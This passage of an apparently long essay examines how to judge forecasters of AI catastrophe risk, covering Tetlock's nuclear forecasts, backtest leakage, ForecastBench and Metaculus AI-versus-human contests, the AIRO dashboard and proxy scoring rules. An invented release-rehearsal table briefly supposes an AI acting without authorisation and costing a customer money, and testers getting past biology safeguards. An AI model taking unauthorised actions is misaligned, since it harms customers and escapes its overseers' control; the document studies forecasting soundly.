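No such attack happened, so the specialists have the better scores so far, but this is only weak evidence that they are the better forecasters. If we treat each group's average as a single forecast, 25 years without an attack favour the specialists by a Bayes factor of $0.89/0.82$, or about 1.09. One nuclear attack in that time would have favoured the generalists by $0.18/0.11$, or about 1.6, and reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the leading forecasters will lose their lead after a sudden catastrophe whenever they were more dismissive of it than everyone else. They also wonder whether leading forecasters are adapted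 to ordinary times, and so more vulnerable than others when extreme events become common.

The strongest reason to doubt that a record from the recent past applies to advanced AI is that AI may change how often catastrophes occur. A forecaster who has learned to expect few of them would then be slow to notice. The reply is that giving a good record no weight would require certainty that such a change has happened, and people who express certainty tend to forecast badly. That is a fair answer to anyone who would ignore track records altogether, but it doesn't show whether such a change is 5% or 50% likely, and neither do the forecasters' past scores.

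Even a perfect record would not always help. Over a century, the two groups gave nearly the same probability of nuclear war, so knowing which group is better doesn't change the estimate. They arrived there differently. If the risk is the same in every period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in $T$ periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T,$$

where $f$ is the chance in a single period. The specialists' 5% per decade compounds to 40% over ten decades, which matches what they said. The generalists' 13% would compound to 75%, far above their 42%. Part of that gap comes from averaging people who disagree with one another, but generalists also strayed further from this formula on proliferation, generally by raising their forecasts too little as the horizon lengthened.

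### Three readings of a zero correlation

The XPT tested more directly whether short-run accuracy is related to estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose risk estimates are most credible. The result has at least three possible explanations.

People who forecast benchmark scores or hydrogen prices well may have no special insight into extinction. But the correlation is a weak test of this, because it compares accuracy with beliefs about risk, and nobody yet knows which beliefs are correct. Even if skill carries over, the correlation could be zero, because accurate forecasters could cluster around the right answer while less accurate ones err equally often in both directions, leaving both groups with the same average estimate. It would be worth checking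 whether the accurate forecasters agree more closely with one another than the rest do.

There may be a link that the sample was too small or too uniform to reveal. Among 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.1 in either direction. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about some risk is 0.3 in the wider population. If skill varies only half as much among the participants, the correlation among them falls to about 0.16. If skill also accounts for only 40% of the variation in their scores on 38 questions, the correlation between those scores and concern falls to about 0.10, which the XPT could easily have missed. These inputs are invented, but participants were certainly more alike than a random group. They had all volunteered for months of forecasting, and the groups among them had scored almost equally well.

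Alternatively, forecasters may disagree about how the world works, on points that short questions don't test. The nuclear war forecasts fit this explanation well. Tetlock had asked the 1997 participants whether they thought nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust. Those who thought it fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and the correlation rose from 0.55 at ten years to 0.77 at a hundred. The same opinion had no correlation with their proliferation forecasts. The correlation with war forecasts is partly a matter of definition, because people who call deterrence fragile should expect more wars, so its growth with the horizon is stronger evidence. Something similar may divide people on AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

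The explanations make different predictions about data that researchers could collect:

| Explanation | Does accuracy up to 2025 predict accuracy in 2030? | Do accurate forecasters hold different views on risk, in a larger and more varied sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill doesn't carry over | No | No |
| The XPT sample hid a link | Yes | Yes |
| Worldview drives the disagreement | Yes | No, or only slightly |

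The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 are relevant to the first comparison. Besides the Bostrom question, they cover computer research spending, employment in rich countries, software's share of the American economy, global temperature, clean energy, and international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. If the people who did well on the first 38 questions also do well on these, skill carries over at least from three-year forecasts to eight-year ones.

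The second comparison needs a more varied group of participants, and the questions due in 2030 will only measure the same people more precisely. A panel with many members of the public, such as LEAP, is better suited to it, provided that every member answers both short questions and questions about long-term risks.

Few of the 2030 results will bear directly on catastrophe. Most forecasts of existential risk by that date were very low, so if no catastrophe occurs, the result will hardly distinguish between them. The Bostrom question has a similar limitation. Experts gave an affirmation a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. If Bostrom makes one, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

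### Superforecasters or domain experts

A company can't wait until 2030 to decide whom to believe, and on long-term AI risk its choice is often between superforecasters and specialists.

The case for superforecasters is that they are well calibrated and use base rates, which helps keep vivid scenarios from swaying their estimates. But a catastrophe without precedent has no obvious base rate, so the forecast may depend almost entirely on which past cases the forecaster treats as comparable. Their calibration is also hardest to verify for rare harms, where it matters most, because checking those forecasts takes a long record.

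One reason to trust domain experts is that they know the mechanisms. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolations, and that scientific breakthroughs look even harder to predict. But it also notes that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, and suggests that AI experts could exploit similar regularities. This applies Treisman's argument about causes to technology, and it supports trusting experts on what AI will be able to do more than on whether anyone will use it to kill people.

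Experts' forecasts give less reason for confidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey in which AI researchers' dates for human-level machines and for the full automation of labour were decades apart. The paper acknowledges that the participants are not known to have unusual forecasting skill and that their answers changed substantially with the wording of the question, but it still describes them as among the people best placed to make an informed guess. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' predictions could not be distinguished from non-experts' or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

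Question wording also affects non-experts' estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. A company should check that two panels answered the same question in the same format before it attributes a gap between their estimates to expertise.

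Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists in nuclear proliferation exaggerated its risk less than generalists did. They had expected the opposite, as many people would, because specialists' careers benefit from attention to the dangers they study. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists also gave a lower probability of nuclear war over the next decade. The finding may not extend to AI, where some researchers entered the field because they were already worried, but it does show that a specialist's high estimate is not, by itself, evidence of professional bias.

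There is now some empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give experts and superforecasters on near-term AI capabilities. Experts gave more probability to the AI results that occurred in the XPT, though four related questions justify only a modest preference for them. Sarma and colleagues write that there is no empirical basis for weighting the groups on AI, but they cite a 2015 book, which predates every AI forecast that has resolved in the XPT. For harms, the nearest evidence is the trial with laboratory novices, where superforecasters came closer to the success rates and virologists came closer to the ratio between those rates. No resolved forecasts of catastrophes favour either group.

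A company can use both kinds of knowledge by splitting the question. For a biological attack, it could ask virologists which steps a model would make easier, and ask superforecasters how often people have attempted such attacks and how often they failed. Virologists can still misjudge the laboratory steps, as they did in that trial, but averaging forecasts offers some protection against such mistakes. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, a group's average forecast was more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, and averaging helped most on the 25-year questions.

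## Trial runs on questions that resolve before the decision

A company that doubts whether skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI risk can give its forecasters new questions that resolve before its next release decision. This trial run can be a short test of general ability, a rehearsal of an earlier release or, for AI forecasters, a backtest, in which the system predicts past events as though they had not happened yet. All of these are quicker than building a track record in tournaments.

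### A one-hour test for people

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, presents a one-hour test for finding good forecasters. According to Telling the Future, a newsletter by a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, part of it consists of puzzles in which people extend patterns, revise a probability when new information comes in, and apply given rules to choose among options. One task checks whether large numbers mislead them, for example into treating 9 in 100 as a bigger share than 1 in 10. The rest of the test asks for forecasts of real events. The researchers score these against a stock of older forecasts, so a company could test five applicants without recruiting hundreds of people for comparison.

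The main claim is that the test explains 75% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters, when a mixed group takes the test and is then scored on a wide variety of other events. This corresponds to a correlation of $\sqrt{0.75}\approx 0.87$ between test results and accuracy. It does not mean that high scorers are right 75% of the time. Telling the Future gives lower figures for the variance explained, more than 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the puzzles alone.

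Even 40% (a correlation of 0.63) is surprisingly high, since reasoning tests correlated at only 0.27 with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. The new puzzles are closer to what forecasters do, and the paper reports that sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The project's forecasters also all had degrees, which probably lowered the correlation found there.

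The same effect makes the test less useful to a company that already has a good shortlist. Suppose the test explains 75% of the variance among all applicants, and the company keeps a group whose test scores have only a third of the standard deviation. The explained variance shrinks from 0.75 to $0.75/9\approx 0.083$, while the unexplained variance stays at 0.25. The test then explains only 25% of the remaining variance. This fits the newsletter's remark that the test is better at picking out the worst forecasters than the best.

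The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. But only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a company that kept only the top quarter of applicants would turn away the other third.

The "one hour" also leaves out the wait for the real questions to resolve, which takes a month or more, so a company with three weeks to decide would have only the puzzle scores. It would do better to test its panel while the model is still in training. A high score would then be decent evidence of general forecasting skill, though it wouldn't show whether the person can judge how much a model helps a novice grow a virus.

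### Rehearsing an earlier release

A company can test that more specific skill by having people forecast one of its own releases. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a company released a model on 1 March and will decide about the next one in September. On 8 February, it froze a folder of what its managers knew: the test results so far, the previous model's system card, the planned safeguards and the terms of access. It then wrote questions about the tests still to come and the first three months of use, each with a deadline and a named judge. The specialist in biological weapons and the tournament winner received the same folder and had four days to answer without consulting each other. By 1 June, every question had resolved.

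| Question | Specialist | Tournament winner | Outcome | Specialist's Brier | Winner's Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores above 60% on a virology benchmark | 80% | 55% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Hired testers get past the biology safeguards in two weeks | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Model completes half of a set of day-long coding tasks | 60% | 70% | No | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Outsiders publish a way past the safeguards within 30 days | 85% | 90% | Yes | 0.02 | 0.01 |
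| A customer loses money through an action nobody authorised | 40% | 20% | No | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Company has to restrict access within three months | 50% | 15% | No | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The specialist is slightly ahead over all six questions, averaging 0.15 against the tournament winner's 0.19, but each does better on a different half. On the three tests, the specialist averages 0.16 and the tournament winner 0.35, which is worse than answering 50% every time. On the three questions about the first months of use, the tournament winner averages 0.02 and the specialist 0.14. In September, the managers would have some reason to start from the specialist's figures for what the new model can do, and from the tournament winner's for what will happen once customers have it.

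Six questions could easily produce this pattern by luck, so a real rehearsal would need a few dozen questions per release. It would also need several releases, because the answers to questions about one model depend on a common factor. To test the same skill it will rely on in February, the company should keep the September conditions as close as possible to February's, with the same kind of folder, the same number of days and the same rules about consulting others.

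A company that did not collect forecasts in February can still rebuild the folder from dated files and run the rehearsal later, but it has to find forecasters who don't know what happened. That rules out staff who ran the tests, but outsiders can take part if the questions concern results the company never published. The question writers should not know the outcomes either, because people who know what happened tend to ask about it.

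Metaculus ran a similar trial with AI forecasters, though not for a release. In the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, its running test of AI forecasters, it ranked "bots" (AI forecasting systems that developers enter) on one set of questions and chose the top ten to face professional forecasters on 99 others. On Metaculus's published leaderboards, six of those ten were also among the ten best bots on the 99 questions, out of 173 entrants. Picking ten at random would have produced fewer than one on average. Both sets of questions came from the same four months, so a trial run six months before a release decision would probably predict less well. The ranking also adds up points, which favors bots that answer more questions. Still, the result suggests that a qualifying round can identify good forecasters.

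### Backtests and how they leak

Developers can test an AI system on past events in a way that no person could be tested. As Hindustan Times points out, they can wipe their bot's memory, give it a snapshot of old data and see how different instructions would have changed its prediction. They can repeat this as often as they like, on hundreds of questions, and have the scores the same day.

The scores measure forecasting skill only if the system has no access to the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information leaks into a backtest.

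Sometimes the existence of the question gives the answer away. In 2021 somebody could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a system that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have resolved yet. Paleka and colleagues examined a dataset whose questions had all resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and found that at least 3.8% of them required no forecasting for this reason. In another dataset the share was at least 10%. For a third, whose makers had generated questions from news articles, even a weak classifier could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions. (One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand.)

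Search engines also leak information from after the forecast date. Developers usually let the system search the web but restrict it to pages from before that date. But pages can be edited without their dates changing. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Later events can also affect how results are ranked. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 gives prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, probably because of what people searched for after the pandemic began.

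The third leak is in the model itself, which may contain information from after its stated training cutoff. Developers publish cutoff dates mainly to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that its cutoff was October 2023 and that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. They concede that it might have guessed, since October newspapers had already discussed a visit.

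A small leak can matter a great deal because good forecasters' scores differ only slightly. In the Good Judgment Project, the ordinary forecasters' market had an average Brier score of about 0.108 and the superforecasters' market about 0.087 (on the single scale). If an ordinary forecaster knew the answers to one question in ten and scored a perfect zero on those, the average would fall to about 0.097, which would close about half the gap.

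Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, searching an archive that nobody has updated, and using events from after the model's release rather than after its stated training cutoff. These rules make it difficult to rehearse a release decision with the newest AI forecaster. The company will want to use that forecaster in September, but if it came out in August, its training data may cover the events after March. Only older systems can take the March rehearsal without this risk.

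Even without leaks, a backtest can be a poor guide to how a system will do on new questions. Many test questions come from prediction markets, and a system that finds the market's price can copy it. Paleka and colleagues would therefore show every system the price and measure how much its forecasts improve on that price. High scores can also come from one lucky bet. In 2024, a system that treated the result of the American presidential election as certain, and adjusted all its other forecasts to match, had about an even chance of an outstanding score on questions about 2025. If developers enter dozens of systems, the top one may well have made such a bet. A system that bets on fast AI progress could get a high score on AI questions in the same way. The remedy is to test on several separate periods, changing both the forecast date and the dates on which the questions resolve.

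Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that fixing these problems would lower any published result. Their paper shows why a company should not rely on a backtest alone, and they recommend confirming results on questions about the future.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions about the future. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from statistical series such as stock prices, economic data and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are more often about one-off events. For each market question, forecasters see the market's price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

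In April 2026, superforecasters still led clearly on market questions, scoring 80.3 on the Brier Index against 75.8 for the best AI system. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May. On 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

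"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim. The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. That is not evidence that they are equally accurate. We can work out the remaining uncertainty on market questions from figures in *The copier line*. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better, each with a standard error of about 0.009. The difference of 0.005 between them therefore has a 95% range from about 0.02 in favour of the superforecasters to 0.03 in favour of Cassi. For scale, the superforecasters' average score on these questions was 0.083.

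Good Judgment had raised several objections in April, before the claim of parity. It objected to comparing forecasts from 2024 with forecasts made today on different questions. It also complained that the test had not shown superforecasters at their best, because they had faced many questions under severe time pressure, had not worked in teams, and had numbered only about eight per question, compared with at least 16 in even the company's most basic paid work. AI developers have since learned the exact form of the dataset questions and can prepare for them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected a system to pass by chance eventually, since new ones take the test every two weeks.

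These objections are mostly fair, and the institute concedes the first, that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But the objections weaken the claim that AI has overtaken the best human teams more than they weaken the claim that AI now forecasts about as well as 39 superforecasters did on one day in July 2024.

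Copying market prices is the more serious problem. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 saw market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The copier line* tested 527 entries in August 2026 and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None clearly beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

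The headline of that analysis is slightly too harsh because it refers to "the price they were handed", when the test uses the market's price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one forecasters saw and somewhat more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Even against the price they saw, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than someone who copied it.

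In the same analysis, the institute runs its own simple language-model forecasters twice on identical questions, with and without the market price. They score 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. Systems such as Cassi's do much more research and may depend on the price far less. But there is no liquid market on whether a model will help someone build a weapon, so a company should ask for any AI forecaster's scores on questions where it had no market price.

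The mix of subjects is another reason for caution. According to a table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,353 of 6,402 ForecastBench questions concerned security and defence, and nearly all of those came from a single database of armed conflicts. A system could do very well on these conflict questions by learning patterns in monthly conflict counts.

### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at almost the same time. In FutureEval, professional forecasters have three days for each question and can discuss it. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compares the median forecast of ten professionals with the median forecast of the ten best bots, using averages instead for questions with a numerical answer.

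The comparison uses the log score. If the professionals gave the actual outcome the probability $p$ and the bots gave it $b$, the bots' score is

$$100\times\ln\left(\frac{b}{p}\right).$$

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.0. Because the score is logarithmic, this means that on a typical question the professionals gave the outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. In the tournament from January to April 2026, the bots averaged −1.25, a difference of just over 1%. The 95% range was −4.9 to 2.4, so the professionals' lead in that tournament may have been luck.

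The gap narrowed faster than Metaculus expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would pass its professionals in mid-2027. But that projection was for single models given the same standard prompt, while the bots on the team had search tools and other software that their developers had built for forecasting.

In the spring, nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot on the 99 questions they shared. The bots as a group did relatively better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no questions, although the samples were small. The gap may also have narrowed partly because of which questions came up, since bots had fallen further behind between late 2024 and mid-2025 for no obvious reason.

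AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup on 5 September 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Its writer works with Preseen, a company that builds these systems, so he had an incentive to present the results as stronger evidence. He still thinks that AI forecasters are now close to human ones.

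Another live test is betting real money, which Paleka and colleagues recommend for any system's final evaluation. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on $100,000 staked on a prediction market, where its AI system bets when its forecast differs from the market price. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was one of the best returns in the market's history, an extreme result among a very large number of traders. FutureSearch's gain is more typical of what a skilled forecaster might earn, though three months of gains could be luck.

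Together, the live contests are stronger evidence than ForecastBench that AI systems forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people, but a release decision depends on less ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI forecasters now match the best people on traditional questions and lists where their skill remains unproven. An earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that something else happens. AI systems and superforecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Telling a system to assume fast progress does not help much, because the system then raises its estimates on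 every AI question without working out the consequences.

### AI forecasts of catastrophe

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It launched with four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median. The models repeat this every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Their main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

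| By the end of | AIRO models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The human figures come from the LEAP panel, which answered a similar question in May and June. Even if no such catastrophe happens by 2050, that outcome will favour the experts by a factor of only $0.98/0.94$, or 1.04.

The first reason the institute's launch post gives for trusting these forecasts is that an AI system had just matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. That system was Cassi's, whereas AIRO uses the models that rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks of general ability. General ability probably helps with forecasting. In Metaculus's spring contest, bots that spent more effort on reasoning beat otherwise identical bots in all eight pairs. But it is an imperfect guide, since GPT-5.1 scored higher than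 the newer GPT-5.2 in the same contest, though the margin could be chance.

Good average scores on a benchmark would not validate forecasts of rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark on which half the questions are coin tosses and the other half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who assigns 5% to every rare event but improves on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. Choosing AI forecasters by such an average selects them mainly for skill on even-odds questions.

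For questions that nobody can score, a company can at least check whether the answers fit together. AIRO gives a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The remaining 0.46 percentage points cover a little over three years, or about 0.14 points a year, so the models imply that the annual risk will rise about fourteenfold after the first year. From 2030 to 2050 it averages about 0.3% a year, and from 2050 to 2100 it falls back to about 0.14%. None of this is contradictory, and one can imagine a story in which the danger peaks in the 2030s or 2040s. But a jump of that size within a year or so calls for an explanation, and the models' written rationales would be the place to look for it. (The medians may also come from different models at different dates, in which case the pattern belongs to no single forecaster.)

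Agreement between the four models is not much of a check either, because their developers trained them on much the same text and all four have access to the same published estimates, including the LEAP panel's. They also don't agree very closely. Their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so replacing one model with a newer one could noticeably change the dashboard's figure in a week when the risk hadn't changed.

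AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. Given a capability score at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast for March 2027, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. This forecast is conditional and concerns AI progress, and AI forecasters have done poorly on both kinds of question. If the models underestimate progress, as they have in the past, their own conditional estimates imply that their headline figure is too low.

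The dashboard's forecasts of smaller harms offer the best prospect of a real test. Besides catastrophes, AIRO forecasts the total harm from AI incidents at various levels of severity, measured in deaths or equivalent illness or economic damage. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) argues that we can observe the smaller losses and that they might well tell us something about larger risks. The extrapolation is long, however. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance to an AI incident that kills a thousand people. One thinks that each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, and the other thinks that it divides the probability by ten. Killing a tenth of humanity is almost six tenfold steps further, so the first forecaster would give it a probability of about 0.3% and the second about 0.00002%. Both would earn the same score on the thousand-death question. To learn which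 forecaster better judges how quickly the risk falls, the company would need outcomes at several levels, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, and these are disasters it must hope never happen.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly that probabilities of human extinction from AI, unlike most of the forecasts we use, do not come from a validated model or method. So far, this objection also applies to AIRO's catastrophe forecasts, since the evidence for them comes from the forecasters' performance on other questions. It is weaker against forecasts of smaller harms over shorter periods, because a company could record AIRO's forecasts of those harms at each release, score them at the next, and find out within a year or two whether they were more accurate than predictions based on a simple count of past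 incidents.

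## Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

A company can compare a forecast about an AI catastrophe in 2050 with other people's forecasts and have a score the same day, without waiting for the outcome. Researchers call closeness to other people's forecasts *intersubjective accuracy*, and Atanasov and Himmelstein rank measures of it just below past accuracy as signs of forecasting skill. These scores are good at weeding out careless forecasters, but they mislead when most forecasters make the same mistake, as most did about AI in 2022.

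### The crowd as a stand-in

The simplest version is the proxy score, which Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. It is a Brier score with a stand-in $z$, such as the average of everyone's forecasts, in place of the outcome:

$$(p-z)^2.$$

A different crowd would have produced a slightly different average, so $z$ depends partly on chance. Suppose the crowd is right on average, so that the mean of $z$ is the true probability $\theta$. The expected proxy score is then

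$$(p-\theta)^2+\text{Var}(z).$$

The variance of $z$ is the same for everyone who answers the question, so only the first term affects the ranking. The same term determines the ranking under the ordinary Brier score, and forecasters again do best by reporting what they believe.

The same formula covers the real outcome, which is a stand-in that can only be 0 or 1. Its variance, $\theta(1-\theta)$, is the largest possible for a stand-in with mean $\theta$, so scoring against an unbiased crowd would separate skill from luck with fewer questions than scoring against real outcomes. Distinguishing forecaster A, who correctly says 70%, from forecaster B, who says 60%, takes about 520 resolved questions. It would take about 25 questions if they were scored against crowds whose forecasts average 70%, with a standard deviation of ten points and independent errors.

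*WOMAC* (2025) uses a similar idea to reduce the effect of luck in prediction contests. It scores experts against a learned combination of their forecasts, because an event with a 5% chance sometimes happens and gives a bad score to the person who said 5%. But the method has to fit that combination to the outcomes, so a company still can't get scores before the outcomes are known.

All this depends on the crowd being unbiased. If its forecasts are off by $b$ on average, the expected proxy score becomes

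$$(p-\theta-b)^2+\text{Var}(z),$$

and the best report is $\theta+b$, the crowd's own error included. Suppose the true probability is 30% and the crowd says 20%. Anyone who says between 10% and 30% gets a better proxy score than a forecaster who knows the truth, while someone who says 5% or 50% still gets a worse one. In general, a proxy score wrongly favours people who err in the same direction as the crowd by less than twice as much. More questions don't help if the bias persists. With a crowd that averaged 60% on A and B's questions, the company would just become more certain that B was better.

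### What proxy scores can find

Only data can show how often a biased crowd misleads in practice. Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on one season of the Good Judgment Project, using only forecasts made in each question's first week. For 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common, they tried to tell which forecaster was better.

For their stand-in they adjusted the crowd's average, because averages tend to be too close to 50%. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Two forecasters each see one private flip, and both flips are heads. Each should give heads a 68% chance on the next flip, so their average is 68%. Someone who had seen both flips would say 76%. To correct for this, Witkowski and colleagues pushed the average $m$ towards 0 or 1 with the formula

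$$z=\frac{m^2}{m^2+(1-m)^2},$$

which turns 70% into about 84%.

With 30 questions, the proxy score picked the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes and 50% for a coin toss. With four or fewer questions, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome scores, presumably because luck affects them less. As the number of questions grew, proxy scores levelled off at a lower accuracy than outcome scores, which suggests that the crowd was somewhat biased.

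Proxy scores did better at predicting who would score well on the same questions used to compute them. On that task, they were as informative as real outcomes from 30 other questions. This is closer to what a company needs, since it wants to know whom to believe on the questions it faces. But these were ordinary geopolitical questions, on which crowds do well.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, tested the idea on online workers who forecast American politics, the economy and COVID-19 around the 2020 election. Their main analyses cover 175 people who took part in all five rounds. For each forecast, they calculated the Brier score the person would get under each possible outcome and averaged those scores using the crowd's probabilities. If the crowd says $c$ on a yes-or-no question, this gives

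$$c(p-1)^2+(1-c)p^2=(p-c)^2+c(1-c).$$

The last term is the same for everybody, so forecasters who answer the same questions at the same time rank in the same order as under the simple proxy score.

The forecasters' average proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with their average Brier scores. To check that this wasn't just because both scores used the same forecasts, Himmelstein and colleagues split 11 questions into a group of five and a group of six in all 462 possible ways. Proxy scores on one group predicted Brier scores on the other almost as well as Brier scores on the first group did. With so few questions, though, Brier scores are themselves noisy.

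Proxy scores were mainly useful for avoiding forecasters who make large errors, and were worse at separating good forecasters from one another. We would expect this if the crowd's own errors are modest, because a forecaster who is very far from the truth is then also far from the crowd. But when two forecasters are each within a few points of the truth, the proxy score may just favour the one who shares the crowd's error.

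Small groups chosen by proxy score, and sometimes a single person chosen that way, forecast about as well as the crowd but no better. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports the same pattern. A company that can afford three forecasters could therefore use proxy scores to choose three who approximate a panel of fifty, but it should not expect them to notice what the fifty would miss.

Anyone who can see the crowd's forecast can copy it and get a perfect proxy score. ForecastBench shows forecasters market prices, so a proxy score against those prices would rank forecasters who simply copied them first. A company should therefore collect everyone's forecasts before showing anyone the average.

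*Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) also aims to find skilled forecasters sooner. One way to do this is to score each forecast repeatedly against later crowd forecasts while its question is still open. A January forecast about the end of the year would get its first score in February, ten months before the outcome, and forecasters can't copy a crowd forecast that doesn't exist yet. How much time this saves depends on the later crowd forecasts. If February's were unbiased and varied by ten points, 25 questions scored after one month could be as informative as 520 questions scored after a year. If they had hardly moved since January, the February score would be little more than an ordinary proxy score.

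### Correcting a noisy answer

Sometimes a company has an early verdict that it knows is often wrong. Suppose its forecasters give the probability that a model's safeguards will fail in a given week, and an automatic monitor reports whether they did. The monitor misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of the weeks without one. If the company treats the monitor's reports as the truth, forecasters score best by predicting what the monitor will report. When the real chance of failure is 1%, the monitor reports a failure in 10.7% of weeks, so a forecast of 10.7% scores best.

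Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to remove this distortion when the error rates are known. Let $x$ be the true outcome, $z$ the monitor's verdict, $e_1$ the chance that it misses a real event and $e_0$ the chance of a false alarm. Write $S_1$ and $S_0$ for the Brier scores a forecast would get if the event did and did not happen. We want corrected scores, $R_1$ when the monitor says yes and $R_0$ when it says no, whose average equals the true score in either case:

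$$(1-e_1)R_1+e_1R_0=S_1,$$

$$e_0R_1+(1-e_0)R_0=S_0.$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$R_1=\frac{(1-e_0)S_1-e_1S_0}{1-e_0-e_1},\qquad R_0=\frac{(1-e_1)S_0-e_0S_1}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

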